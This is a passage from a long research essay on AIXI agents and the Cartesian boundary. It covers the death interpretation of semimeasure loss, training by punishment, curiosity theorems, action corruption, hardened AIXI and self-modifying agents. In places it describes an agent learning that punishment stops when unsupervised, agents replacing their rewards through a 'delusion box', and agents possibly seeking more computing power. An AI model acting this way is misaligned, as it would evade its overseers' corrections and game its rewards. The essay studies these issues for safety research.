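A third possibility is that the missing probability stands for ignorance, and AIXI has no prediction for that part. Hutter, who co-wrote the paper on death, later explored this reading with Cole Wyeth in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). They describe death as the mainstream interpretation, but they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program can get stuck for reasons unrelated to danger, such as searching for a number that doesn't exist.

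To make decisions, such an agent considers every way of spreading the missing 10% over the possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, under which the agent judges each plan by the least favourable spread. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future gives a reward of 0 at every step, the same as death. The agent then behaves the same way as one that expects to die.

The two readings differ when the lowest reward isn't 0. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the pessimist assumes that missing probability means −1 at every step, so it has no reason to jump off the cliff. Shifting all rewards by a constant no longer changes its choices, because the worst case shifts by the same amount.

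They can also come apart in the other direction. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action pays 1 point. The risky one has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before any reward arrives, and otherwise pays 2 points. The first reward counts for half its value, the second for a quarter, and so on. Under these rules, always taking the safe action is worth 1 point. The value of always taking the risky one depends on what the missing 50% means:

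| Reading of the missing probability | Value of the risky action | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 4/3 | Risky |
| None (normalised) | 2 | Risky |

The pessimist takes the risky action because it cannot consider a future in which it gets nothing. The lowest reward in this environment is 1 point, so even the worst future it can consider gives 1 point per step.

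Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. A better-justified form of normalisation might be the right answer. Still, their doubt about the death reading seems well founded. The true environment's loss is a real chance that the percepts will stop, but AIXI's estimate of it comes from whichever programs happen to get stuck, and AIXI's own experience can only push that estimate towards 0.

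### Expecting death without knowing its cause

If the death reading is correct, AIXI could give a high probability to its percepts stopping after an anvil falls on its head. It would then avoid the anvil, as long as its rewards aren't negative, but it still wouldn't know that its hardware does its thinking.

The program that simulates a physical world and reads the percepts off a camera receives AIXI's actions as input, so it doesn't need the simulated processor to produce them. If an anvil crushes the camera, the percepts may stop. But if it crushes the processor and misses the camera, the program can keep producing percepts, and the robot's arms can keep moving in response to commands that the processor no longer computes. AIXI would be right to fear the first accident, but it would see no danger in the second, which is just as fatal.

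AIXI could also favour a program in which the percepts stop when the processor breaks. That program would correctly predict the end of the percepts, but only as a rule that no percepts follow a certain event. The later maxima in AIXI's formula would not change, so AIXI would still plan to choose perfectly at every step for which it expects a percept.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger argues that a program that halts predicts the end of everything, AIXI included, whereas an embedded agent can picture a world that carries on without it. Another commenter disagrees, because AIXI's programs can contain models of the entire universe, including states of the world without the agent. The commenter has a point, since a program could go on simulating the world forever without printing another percept. AIXI would treat this program like any other that gets stuck, because AIXI counts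 only rewards that arrive in percepts. But even then, AIXI would not learn from this program that its own choices had come from the box under the anvil.

Reading semimeasure loss as the chance of death doesn't help with damage that leaves the agent running. The robot that walks past a magnet and forgets the door code still receives percepts, as does the agent whose controller jams on the blue button, so there is no semimeasure loss in either case. Both agents could estimate their chance of dying perfectly and still make the mistake.

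## Can rewards and warnings teach the agent to protect its hardware?

Trainers could try to keep AIXI away from anvils by lowering its reward whenever it approaches danger. Xia proposes this in *The Problem with AIXI*, following Hutter's suggestion that a human could watch AIXI and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. For example, the trainer would lower the reward a little when the robot starts to lift an anvil over its head, and raise it when the robot backs away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI avoids actions that it expects to reduce its reward, so in Xia's view it doesn't need to understand that they would kill it.

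### The case for training

No trainer could rehearse every accident, so the proposal relies on AIXI's ability to generalise. Xia claims that after eight deadly things have each hurt AIXI a little as they approached, it would predict the ninth pretty well. Suppose a separate rule for each hazard takes 10 bits, while the single rule "Reward falls when something is about to damage the body" takes 25. Eight rules take 80 bits, so the program with the single rule starts with $2^{55}$ times as much weight. The single rule also covers hazards the agent has never met, and a program that made an exception for anvils would need extra bits.

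Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's dialogue and the post before it. One compares the training to bringing up a child. Adults use punishments and some deception to keep children away from dangerous experiments, and later teach them to do certain dangerous things safely. The researcher thinks AIXI might be easier to bring up than a teenager, because it explores no more than is rational, but admits that the method could be very hard to keep up for long. Another expects AIXI to learn enough about its body by observing it, much as children start with an egocentric view and slowly find that an objective one is more useful.

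Hutter seems to agree. According to a commenter who had discussed the problem with him, he thinks it will not matter in practice. People can see their own hand as they write, and AIXI could build a model of its hardware in the same way, by using its camera to watch itself act. The commenter adds that this model might leave out the part that produces and stores AIXI's actions, which would be a serious gap because the anvil would crush that part.

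A parent in the same discussion writes that, without constant supervision, their children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake. Bensinger partly accepts the comparison. He says his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started out with no conception of death and eventually arrived at one, but he doubts that training would get it there.

### What the agent learns from its trainer

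Bensinger's first reason is that training teaches AIXI what its trainers think is deadly, and they may be wrong. Suppose a cleaning solvent slowly dissolves the insulation around the robot's processor, and nobody in the lab knows this. The rule about damage to the body fits every punishment so far, but so does the rule "Reward falls when the trainer sees something that looks dangerous". The second rule is the true one, because the trainer presses the button. An agent that has learned this expects no punishment for using the solvent, so it may well use it to clean its processor. Better prediction wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would only learn the true rule sooner.

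AIXI could also learn that the punishments stop when the trainer leaves. Bensinger imagines it noticing that a hand moves towards the button just before each punishment. AIXI would then suspect that it wouldn't be punished for walking along the cliff unsupervised, and it could confirm this the first time it was alone. Unlike a fall, this experiment leaves the agent working, so it can use what it has learned.

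Engineers could replace the hand with a sensor. Hutter's robot, whose reward depends partly on its battery level, needs nobody to watch the battery. Similarly, a robot could lose reward whenever it came within a metre of a steep drop. But such a sensor covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and nobody thought of the solvent. Penalising the robot for approaching a drop would also get in the way of some jobs. A robot curing cancer can avoid cliffs altogether, as Bensinger points out, but one that rescues mountaineers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement can be fatal.

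### A small fine and a large prize

Training could fail even if the trainers knew every danger and always supervised AIXI. It teaches AIXI to avoid small, temporary losses of reward, but a fall from a cliff would end all its future reward. Bensinger argues that if AIXI suspects there is a large reward at the bottom, it will jump to find out, because it judges that to be prudent.

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 units of reward per step and has 1,000 steps left. Its trainer has taken away 5 units each time it held an anvil over its processor, so it expects to lose 5 units if it drops the anvil. It also assigns a 1% probability to a program in which dropping the anvil earns it 1 extra unit per step for 1,000 steps. The expected gain from that possibility is 10 units, twice the penalty, so the robot drops the anvil. In fact, the anvil has a 50% chance of crushing the processor, in which case the robot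 would lose the 500 units it was going to earn. An agent that knew this would compare an expected loss of 250 units with the expected gain of 10 and would not drop the anvil.

More warnings of the same kind would not help, because the program with the prize and the program without it differ only in what they predict when the robot drops the anvil. Both predict a fine when it lifts the anvil, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor after each warning, and the program with the prize keeps its 1% chance relative to the other.

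The trainer could raise the fine instead. Anything above 10 units would deter this robot, and a fine of more than 1,000 would deter it even if it were sure of the prize. Bensinger thinks the punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still hope to collect, and he warns that avoiding it might then dominate AIXI's behavior. If rewards can't go below 0, a large fine also takes a long time to demonstrate, because the trainer can only withhold the robot's 0.5 units per step. A fine of 11 units takes 22 steps, and one of 500 takes the rest of the robot's life. Xia briefly suggests punishments that grow towards infinity, but takes this back when Bensinger objects that tiny probabilities of infinite loss would then determine AIXI's decisions.

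The robot would also refuse if it gave a probability of more than about 1% to losing the 500 units, because the expected loss would then be greater than the 5 units by which the prize exceeds the fine. It could reach that estimate without a complete theory of its own hardware, but it would need some reason to think the loss was that likely, and the trainer's small fines don't provide one.

### Mistakes that no learner can undo

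Part of this difficulty would exist even without the Cartesian boundary. One of the anonymous researchers points out that any learner, including a human, may drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is a bad idea. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. For example, a maze is ergodic if you can always retrace your steps, but not if it has a bottomless pit. In an ergodic world the agent can recover from every mistake, so it can safely try everything.

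A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue argues that a foolish AIXI would waste money but threaten nobody. In the commenter's view, pain protects people well enough even though they sometimes still do fatal things, and trainers could accept a similar accident rate. Bensinger answers that the cause of the accidents matters as well as their number, because an agent can fill gaps in its data more easily than it can correct the probabilities it starts with.

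Suppose two robots have each watched anvils fall on 100 machines of their own model, and 50 of the machines never moved again. The robot that regards itself as one more machine of this kind concludes that it has a 50% chance of losing its 500 units, and refuses the experiment.

AIXI might predict what happens to the 101st machine just as accurately. But, as with the destroyed twin, it would refuse only if it also assigned more than about 1% probability to programs in which the destruction of that machine ends AIXI's own reward. Both robots lacked the same facts before the demonstration, so any difference that remains afterwards is due to how they model themselves.

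### A theorem about curiosity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption, enough curiosity will destroy or disable any agent in a dangerous world. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

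The theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the most that any policy could get from that point on. This standard is lenient because it compares policies only from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if no policy would do better from the bottom. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent's true prospects don't converge to the maximum reward, because if they did, the agent could stop exploring.

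Suppose the agent has pulled a rope under a hanging anvil five times, with no harm and no benefit, and never pulls it again. We can describe a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which a sixth pull would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss this reward, so it wouldn't be optimal in that world. To be optimal in every computable world, it has to pull the rope again. The same argument applies after every later pull, and to every other computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up, so the agent has to keep trying all of them.

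If each pull has at least a 1% chance of bringing down the anvil, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With probability 1, the agent eventually either brings down the anvil or permanently loses the opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer find any way to destroy itself, because such an agent could do very little else in the real world. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average.

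This proof doesn't depend on what an agent believes about its own hardware, so it applies equally to an embedded agent that is asymptotically optimal. The theorem is therefore not evidence that Cartesian agents are especially prone to self-destruction. It also doesn't apply to AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. The agent discounts each later step by a further 10%. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875 per step on average, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should try it. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the change is still to come drops to 1 in 103.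 Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on, even if the uncertain one would give 1 from step 101.

One of the anonymous researchers calls AIXI's lack of a guarantee a blessing, because trainers could in principle keep the agent away from a danger indefinitely. The researcher expects an optimistic version of AIXI, which explores more, to be much harder to control. A pessimistic version might be very easy to control, but someone would have to push it to do anything.

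Cohen and colleagues propose a different safeguard, an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to 0. This can work better than a punishment button when a danger is too complicated for the mentor to recognise, because the mentor may still never do the unfamiliar things that lead to it. But when Mentee doesn't defer, it chooses actions that maximise expected reward under its beliefs. If it plans its later choices as AIXI does, it could still drop an anvil on its own hardware without encouragement from the mentor.

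### The choice of universal computer

The lengths of AIXI's programs depend on the universal computer $U$, also called the reference machine. A different universal computer could easily add or remove two bits, which can be enough to decide whether AIXI tries the anvil. In the example of the 1% prize, if the program with the prize were two bits longer, the chance of the prize would fall to about 0.25%. The prize would then be worth 2.5 units, less than the fine of 5, and the robot would leave the anvil alone.

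The choice of universal computer matters less and less for an agent that only predicts, because changing it adds only a limited number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such protection. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it avoids. If a false initial belief about an action keeps AIXI from taking it, AIXI may never learn that the belief is false.

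Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy, such as "Sweep the floor and never touch the anvil". Let $\xi$ stand for AIXI's ordinary beliefs, and let $\nu$ be a world that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new beliefs are

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

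where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that it lives in $\nu$. With rewards between 0 and 1, any departure from the policy is then worth less than 0.01 per step on average. So AIXI keeps sweeping as long as it expects to earn more than that by sweeping. Its experience never weakens its belief in $\nu$ either, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions about an agent that sweeps.

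The theorem also applies to the policy "Sweep the floor for 99 steps, then drop the anvil on your head", so AIXI will follow it if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. AIXI therefore never touches the anvil under one choice of universal computer $U$, but drops it at step 100 under another. Both versions satisfy Hutter's definition, so whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on the choice of $U$.

Leike and Hutter call such choices unlucky or adversarial, and no sensible designer would make them on purpose. They also construct a universal computer on which all actions look equally good to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, though they admit it is unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the lifetime. But nobody has found a natural universal computer that would settle the matter, and the robot with the 1% prize needed a difference of only two bits.

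A designer could try to use the dogmatic prior to protect the hardware. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia similarly suggests starting AIXI's life in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that a fear strong enough to stop AIXI from testing it might also frighten AIXI away from other things, while a weaker fear would not survive AIXI's experiments. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of the first problem, because it makes AIXI afraid of everything except one policy. To make AIXI fear only damage to its hardware, the designer would have to specify in advance which actions cause damage, and might not know about the solvent.

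The usual remedy for a bad universal computer is more exploration. Leike and Hutter recommend adding it to AIXI, and Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks one world at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. More exploration would free AIXI from a false fear of the anvil. But an agent that explores enough to overcome any false fear will also try actions it is right to fear. Cohen and colleagues examine three asymptotically optimal agents, including the Thompson sampling agent, and all three explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated.

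## Can the agent learn that its hardware matters by having it tampered with?

Engineers could also interfere with the processor itself, a little at a time and without lasting harm, and let the agent watch how its behaviour changes. People have learned about their own minds this way. If an electrode in someone's brain changes what they do, that is good evidence that the brain makes the decisions. AIXI's formula cannot represent that conclusion, but some AIXI researchers think the agent could learn something nearly as useful.

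### Swapped arms

One of the three anonymous researchers argues that AIXI needs no new concept to cope with damage to its chip. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, choosing one action has the effect of another. For example, a technician swaps the cables to the robot's arms, so the command "left" now moves the right arm. AIXI believes it chose "left", but its camera shows the right arm moving. A program that swaps the two commands from step 718 onwards predicts this, and AIXI's class of programs includes it. Once that program has gained enough weight, AIXI sends "right" whenever it wants to move the left arm.

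The researcher concludes that if damage changes AIXI's actions in a computable way, AIXI just has another computable environment to learn. If the change follows no computable rule, AIXI can't understand it, but neither can a computable agent.

According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people have mostly got along fine as dualists. A commenter objected that pain protects people whatever they believe, and that those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth agrees that it would be wise to give AIXI some equivalent of pain, but he thinks a sufficiently smart agent could learn to protect its hardware without it, provided engineers first tampered with that hardware safely.

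He and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether tampering would teach AIXI anything. They eventually found that they had been using slightly different definitions of how AIXI behaves once its history contains an action it would not have chosen.

### A friend at the controls

The argument about the swapped arms assumes that AIXI's history records "left", the action its policy computed. But the history might instead record "right", the action the robot carried out. Wyeth uses the term "action corruption" for interference that makes these two actions differ. If the history records the action carried out, it becomes off-policy, meaning it contains actions that AIXI's policy would not have chosen.

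AIXI's definition can leave its behaviour on such a history open. Wyeth and Hutter note that if AIXI is defined only as the policy with the highest expected reward from the first step, the usual condition on its choices need not hold off-policy. Behaving badly in situations it never reaches doesn't lower a policy's expected reward. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that differ only in their off-policy behaviour. One always takes action A. The other does the same, except that it would take action B after one particular history in which it had already taken B. Neither agent ever takes B of its own accord, so they behave identically in every ordinary environment, but forcing each of them to take B could reveal the difference.

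The natural way to fill the gap is to apply AIXI's formula to whatever actions the history contains. Wyeth compares this version to someone in an armchair who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. From the friend's mistakes, the person learns how the game responds to bad moves, but nothing about themselves. When the technician swaps the cables, this AIXI computes "left", but it finds "right" in its history and sees the right arm move. That fits a program in which every command works normally. So the next time it wants to move the left arm, it computes "left" again and the right arm moves again, however often it tries.

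Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a more dangerous example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster, where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. The usual version of AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms and would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

### The whisky experiment

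Ordinary learning algorithms can make this mistake too. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained four of them on a small grid where an agent walks to a goal and can pass over a bottle of whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moves at random, which makes the goal harder to reach. Langlois and Everitt biased the random moves away from the goal so that drunkenness would be a disadvantage on such a small grid.

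Q-learning, a standard method, learned to head for the whisky. It values an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, so its estimates contain the same optimistic maximum as AIXI's formula. It also learns from the moves the agent carries out. If a drunk agent means to go right and stumbles left, Q-learning records that a step to the left led one square to the left. That record is accurate, but it gives the algorithm no reason to avoid whisky. A version of Sarsa, another algorithm, made the same mistake because it valued the next step by the move its policy would have picked.

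The other two algorithms learned to avoid the bottle. One was a version of Sarsa that valued the next step by the move the agent actually made. The other was an evolution strategy, which compares the total rewards of whole policies and so accounts for the reward lost to drunkenness without having to identify the cause.

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would also learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded each action before the whisky changed it. Choosing "right" would then sometimes move the agent left, but only after it had drunk the whisky, and the algorithm could learn this like any other fact about the grid.

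Recording the intended action works when the fault lies between the processor and the limbs, as with the swapped cables. But an electrode inside the processor could change the choice itself, and the machine would then record the wrong choice as its own.

### Recomputing the past

Wyeth and Hutter's alternative doesn't rely on a stored record of choices. Wyeth calls it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. At every step, it ignores the actions in its history and works out from the percepts alone what it would have chosen. The first action depends on nothing. That action and the first percept determine the second action, and so on:

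$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \, a^*_2 e_2 \cdots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's ordinary policy, with a fixed tie-breaking rule so that the calculation has only one answer. Hardened AIXI then takes the next action as if it had acted this way all along. Wyeth considers this similar to a method that Alexander and colleagues tested, in which an agent checks whether it would have taken its past actions.

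With the cables swapped, hardened AIXI recomputes "left" and feeds it to its programs as the action, but the camera saw the right arm move. Only programs that model the commands as swapped predict this correctly, so hardened AIXI discards the others.

Wyeth proves a general result about this. Let $a$ be the action the agent computes and $a'$ the one it carries out. The corruption function $f$ gives the probability of each $a'$, depending on $a$ and on what has happened so far. For an environment $\mu$, write $\mu(e \,\|\, a)$ for the probability of the percepts $e$ given the actions $a$. We can then define a new environment, $\mu_f$, with the fault built in:

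$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i},\, a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every series of actions that the agent might have carried out instead of the ones it computed. Suppose that pressing a red button earns 1 point and pressing a blue one earns none, and that a fault makes the robot press the wrong button 30% of the time. In $\mu_f$, the robot has a 70% chance of earning the point if it chooses red and a 30% chance if it chooses blue.

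The theorem implies that

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{hard}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. The left side belongs to hardened AIXI in the environment $\mu$, with hardware that suffers from the fault $f$. The right side belongs to ordinary AIXI with perfect hardware, in the environment $\mu_f$. So hardened AIXI does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would if the fault were part of the world.

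The proof starts from the fact that hardened AIXI's computed actions depend only on the percepts. The actions it carries out are therefore a hidden step between its computed actions and the next percept. Adding up the probabilities of all possible hidden steps gives $\mu_f$ by definition, so every series of percepts, including rewards, has the same probability on both sides.

If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI's class contains it. The anonymous researcher's argument therefore works for hardened AIXI, though not for ordinary AIXI. Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. But it can't do better than ordinary AIXI would in $\mu_f$, and ordinary AIXI can do very badly with an unlucky choice of universal computer.

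### Twenty movements and a magnet

Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the robot's processor for ten movements, then take it away for another ten. Afterwards, the robot recomputes its choices and compares them with the movements its camera recorded. Three of the ten movements made with the magnet nearby differ from the recomputed choices, while none of the other ten do.

One possible rule is that 30% of movements go wrong when the magnet is on, and none when it is off. This rule gives these results a probability of $0.3^3 \times 0.7^7$, or about 0.0022. Another is that 15% of movements go wrong whether the magnet is on or off, which gives them a probability of $0.15^3 \times 0.85^{17}$, or about 0.0002. The results are about 10 times as likely under the magnet rule.

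The magnet rule may need a longer program, since it has to refer to the magnet. If the program is five bits longer, the magnet rule starts out 32 times less likely than the constant rule, and the constant rule is still about three times as likely after the test. If the engineers repeat the test and get the same results, the combined evidence favors the magnet rule by about 109 to 1, which is enough to make it the more likely rule. They should also switch the magnet on and off in an irregular order. Otherwise, a rule such as "The first ten movements are unreliable" would fit the first test just as well.

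The usual version of AIXI learns nothing from these tests. Its history lists the movements the robot made, and they all match what its camera shows, so there is no fault to explain.

### From the magnet to the anvil

In Wyeth's argument about the anvil, engineers show AIXI plenty of data about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its processor before giving it powerful limbs. The tampering works through the same laws of physics that AIXI is learning from its other data, so a program that already contains those laws needs few extra bits to describe how they disturb the chip. Such a program also predicts that a crushed chip will send no useful commands. AIXI still plans to choose perfectly after the anvil falls, but the program predicts that those choices will have no effect and that AIXI may never get reward again.

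The robot that gave a 1% chance to a 1,000-unit prize for dropping the anvil had 500 units of ordinary reward to lose. Even without a fine, it will refuse to drop the anvil if it gives more than about a 2% chance to programs in which the anvil disables it for good. Tampering, unlike the trainer's small fines, gives it evidence about such programs.

But a harmless test is one the robot recovers from, so a program in which every fault ends soon after the disturbance would fit all the tests. If the robot expects the anvil to spoil ten movements, it expects to lose only 5 units, so it will still drop the anvil for a prize worth 10 on average. It has to learn from other objects that crushed things stay crushed. A program that treats the chip like any other object predicts the same for the chip, without the extra rule needed for a chip that repairs itself. This makes the fatal prediction plausible,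 but its weight still depends on the choice of universal computer.

Tampering could also lead AIXI to conclude that its choices never matter and that it is only watching, because the robot's processor is a physical object that produces the robot's movements whether or not anyone interferes with it. Wyeth doubts this. To predict the movements from physics alone, a program would have to simulate AIXI, which no program can do exactly. A program that receives the computed action as input can predict the movement easily as long as the hardware works. AIXI would therefore treat its choices as effective except when the magnet overrides them.

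In the wiki entry, Fox cautiously notes an argument that the proposal "may patch the anvil problem in practice". Wyeth doesn't claim that AIXI would come to understand what it is. Hardened AIXI avoids anvils because it learns that damage to the chip stops its choices from having their usual effects, though it never believes that those choices come from the chip.

The agent may need side-channels to learn that its hardware matters. These are the ways the world affects a computation other than through its percepts. A person can read in a manual that a computer runs on a chip and conclude that damaging the chip would change what the computer does, but Wyeth suspects that hardened AIXI could not conclude that it is part of the universe merely from seeing that computers exist. If so, engineers would have to disturb its hardware, and keep it away from anvils by other means until they had.

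### Hidden movements and tamperers who read the code

The theorem holds even if the robot can't see its own arms. But hardened AIXI ignores the actions in its history, so without a camera it can't tell which movements it really made. Suppose a blind robot chooses the red button and gets no points. Its finger may have gone to the blue button, or the red button may sometimes give no points. Both explanations predict the same rewards, so the robot could go on preferring red without finding out that the fault is in its own processor. Wyeth therefore adds the assumption that the percepts contain an image of every action, as if AIXI could see itself in a mirror.

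The corruption function can be random, as with the magnet, but it has to be computable. It also has to operate on the action the agent has computed. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about their own remedy, which fails if the interference depends on the agent's whole policy.

Alexander and colleagues have built environments of this second type, which simulate the agent to find out what it would do elsewhere. In one, a quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent gains 1 point if it presses the button and loses 1 point if it doesn't. In the other rooms, the agent loses 1 point if it would have pressed a button there and gains 1 point if it wouldn't have. An agent that presses every button loses half a point per turn on average, and one that never presses any gains half a point. Four standard learning algorithms lost between 0.24 and 0.50 points per turn. An engineer could interfere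 with a robot in the same way, by running a copy of it and jamming the robot's arms whenever the copy misbehaved. If the robot ran AIXI, the engineer's simulation would not be computable, so the theorem would not apply.

### Approximations

Hardened AIXI recomputes its past choices exactly, which no real machine could do. Wyeth says his argument about the anvil is well founded only for a very good physical approximation of AIXI. Recomputing also multiplies the running time by roughly the number of steps so far, so an agent that has taken 1,000 steps would do about 1,000 times as much work for the next one.

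An approximation that has more computing time today than it had yesterday may also find better actions than the ones it chose then, and those differences will look like faults. Suppose this adds two mismatches to each half of the magnet test, so the robot now finds 5 mismatches in 10 with the magnet on and 2 in 10 with it off. The evidence then favors a rule of 50% with the magnet on and 20% with it off over a constant 35% by less than 3 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 before.

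A real magnet would also disturb the recomputation while it was near the chip. This matters less if the engineers remove the magnet before the robot checks its past choices, as long as its record of percepts is intact.

### Damage to memory

The theorem assumes that the record of percepts survives, because $f$ changes only the actions. Hardened AIXI therefore seems to share ordinary AIXI's blind spot about its own memory. For example, suppose the robot that forgot a door code because it walked past a magnet recomputes its choice at the keypad from a blank record. It gets a guess, and its camera shows that it entered that guess, so nothing looks wrong to it.

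A backup could help. If engineers later restored the full record, the robot would recompute the right code and see from the camera's pictures that it had entered a different one. After a few such trials, it would favour a program in which the magnet in the short corridor randomises the digits the robot types, and it would start taking the long corridor. No program can describe the memory failure exactly, but this one is good enough to get the robot through the door, even though it wrongly places the fault in the typing.

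### Upgrades

The machine that found the best button only 60% of the time turned down an upgrade to 90% because it already expected to find the best button every time. A hardened version might accept the upgrade. Suppose it recomputes 100 old choices overnight, when it has plenty of time, and finds that 40 were wrong. It would treat its slow thinking as a fault that occurs 40% of the time. If it had also learned that a faster processor cuts the rate to 10%, it would expect to earn more with the upgrade.

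Wyeth himself raises the possibility that approximations with more computing power would regard their earlier mistakes as corrupted actions and conclude that still more computing power would reduce the corruption. He hasn't been able to prove this, because the approximations might not converge as their computing power grows.

Even if he is right, the machine would see only the benefits it could check by recomputing. If a new processor found better actions than the overnight calculation did, the machine would count them as errors because they differed from the choices it recomputed. When a commenter suggested that an approximation of AIXI could foresee the effects of losing computing power but not those of a large upgrade, Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases. He regards it as an open question whether hardened AIXI would seek more computing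 power.

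## Does an agent that can rewrite its own code foresee the result?

Hardened AIXI treats every change in its own thinking as a fault between its choices and its movements. This works for magnets and swapped cables, but it is an odd way to model a program that the agent has rewritten on purpose. After a rewrite, the old program makes no more choices that a fault could distort. To foresee the result, the agent has to work out what the new program will do.

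### Code that the world can read and write

Two papers describe agents modelled closely on AIXI that can change their own code. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code but not change it. In the companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) place the agent's program in the environment, like a text file on a disk, and let the environment change it too. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action and a proposal for its next program. The environment sends back a percept and the program that will run next, which may be the old one, the proposed one or a different one.

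The agent gives an action $a$ after a history $h$ the value

$$v(h,a) = \sum_{e,\,c} \rho(e,c \mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,u(h') + v(h',\,c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

Here $\rho(e,c \mid h,a)$ is the probability that the environment returns the percept $e$ and the program $c$. The longer history $h'$ includes both, and $u(h')$ is its utility, which for a reward-seeking agent is the latest reward. The full formula also gives each future step a weight. The important term is $c(h')$, the action that the new program will choose, where AIXI's formula has a maximum over all actions.

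This one change removes the mistakes described earlier. If the blue button jams the controller, the next program is "Press blue whatever you see", so the agent values the blue button at 6 points instead of 13.2 and presses red, which is worth 10. If deleting some files would leave the agent without a working program, it counts zero points for the nine steps after the deletion. Deleting the files is then worth 0.6 points and keeping them is worth 5.0, so the agent keeps them.

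Ring and Orseau don't remove the boundary completely, though. The text of the program is in the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. In their model, an anvil could garble the program but could not crush the machine that executes it. (Orseau and Ring later proposed a measure of intelligence for agents whose computation takes place inside the environment.)

### The Simpleton Gambit

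An agent can foresee the result of a rewrite and still choose to cripple itself. Orseau and Ring examine this with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry describes it, the agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by changing itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action. An agent that maximises reward accepts the offer if it is genuine. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it gets very little reward and can't do anything about it.

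Suppose an agent has ten steps left and normally earns 0.5 points per step. Someone offers it 1 point per step to become a simpleton, and it thinks the offer is genuine with probability $p$. If the offer is false, the simpleton earns nothing. An agent that uses the formula above compares $10p$ with 5, so it accepts only if $p$ is more than 50%.

A Cartesian agent expects to go back to its ordinary work if the first step brings no reward, so it values accepting at $10p + 4.5(1-p)$ points. This is more than 5 when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. If $p$ is 10%, the agent accepts and expects 5.05 points, but it will earn only 1 point on average.

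### From reward to survival

Ring and Orseau also let their agents tamper with their own inputs. They imagine a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that runs any program the agent gives it. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to replace every reward with the maximum of 1, and it will do so once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it earns 0.5 per step without the box, a probability of two thirds is enough.

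If nothing could change the agent's program, it could then enjoy its maximum reward forever. But if the environment can overwrite the program, the agent has to worry that its replacement will switch the reward off. Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 when its original program is in place and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two agents behave in exactly the same way under the following conditions:

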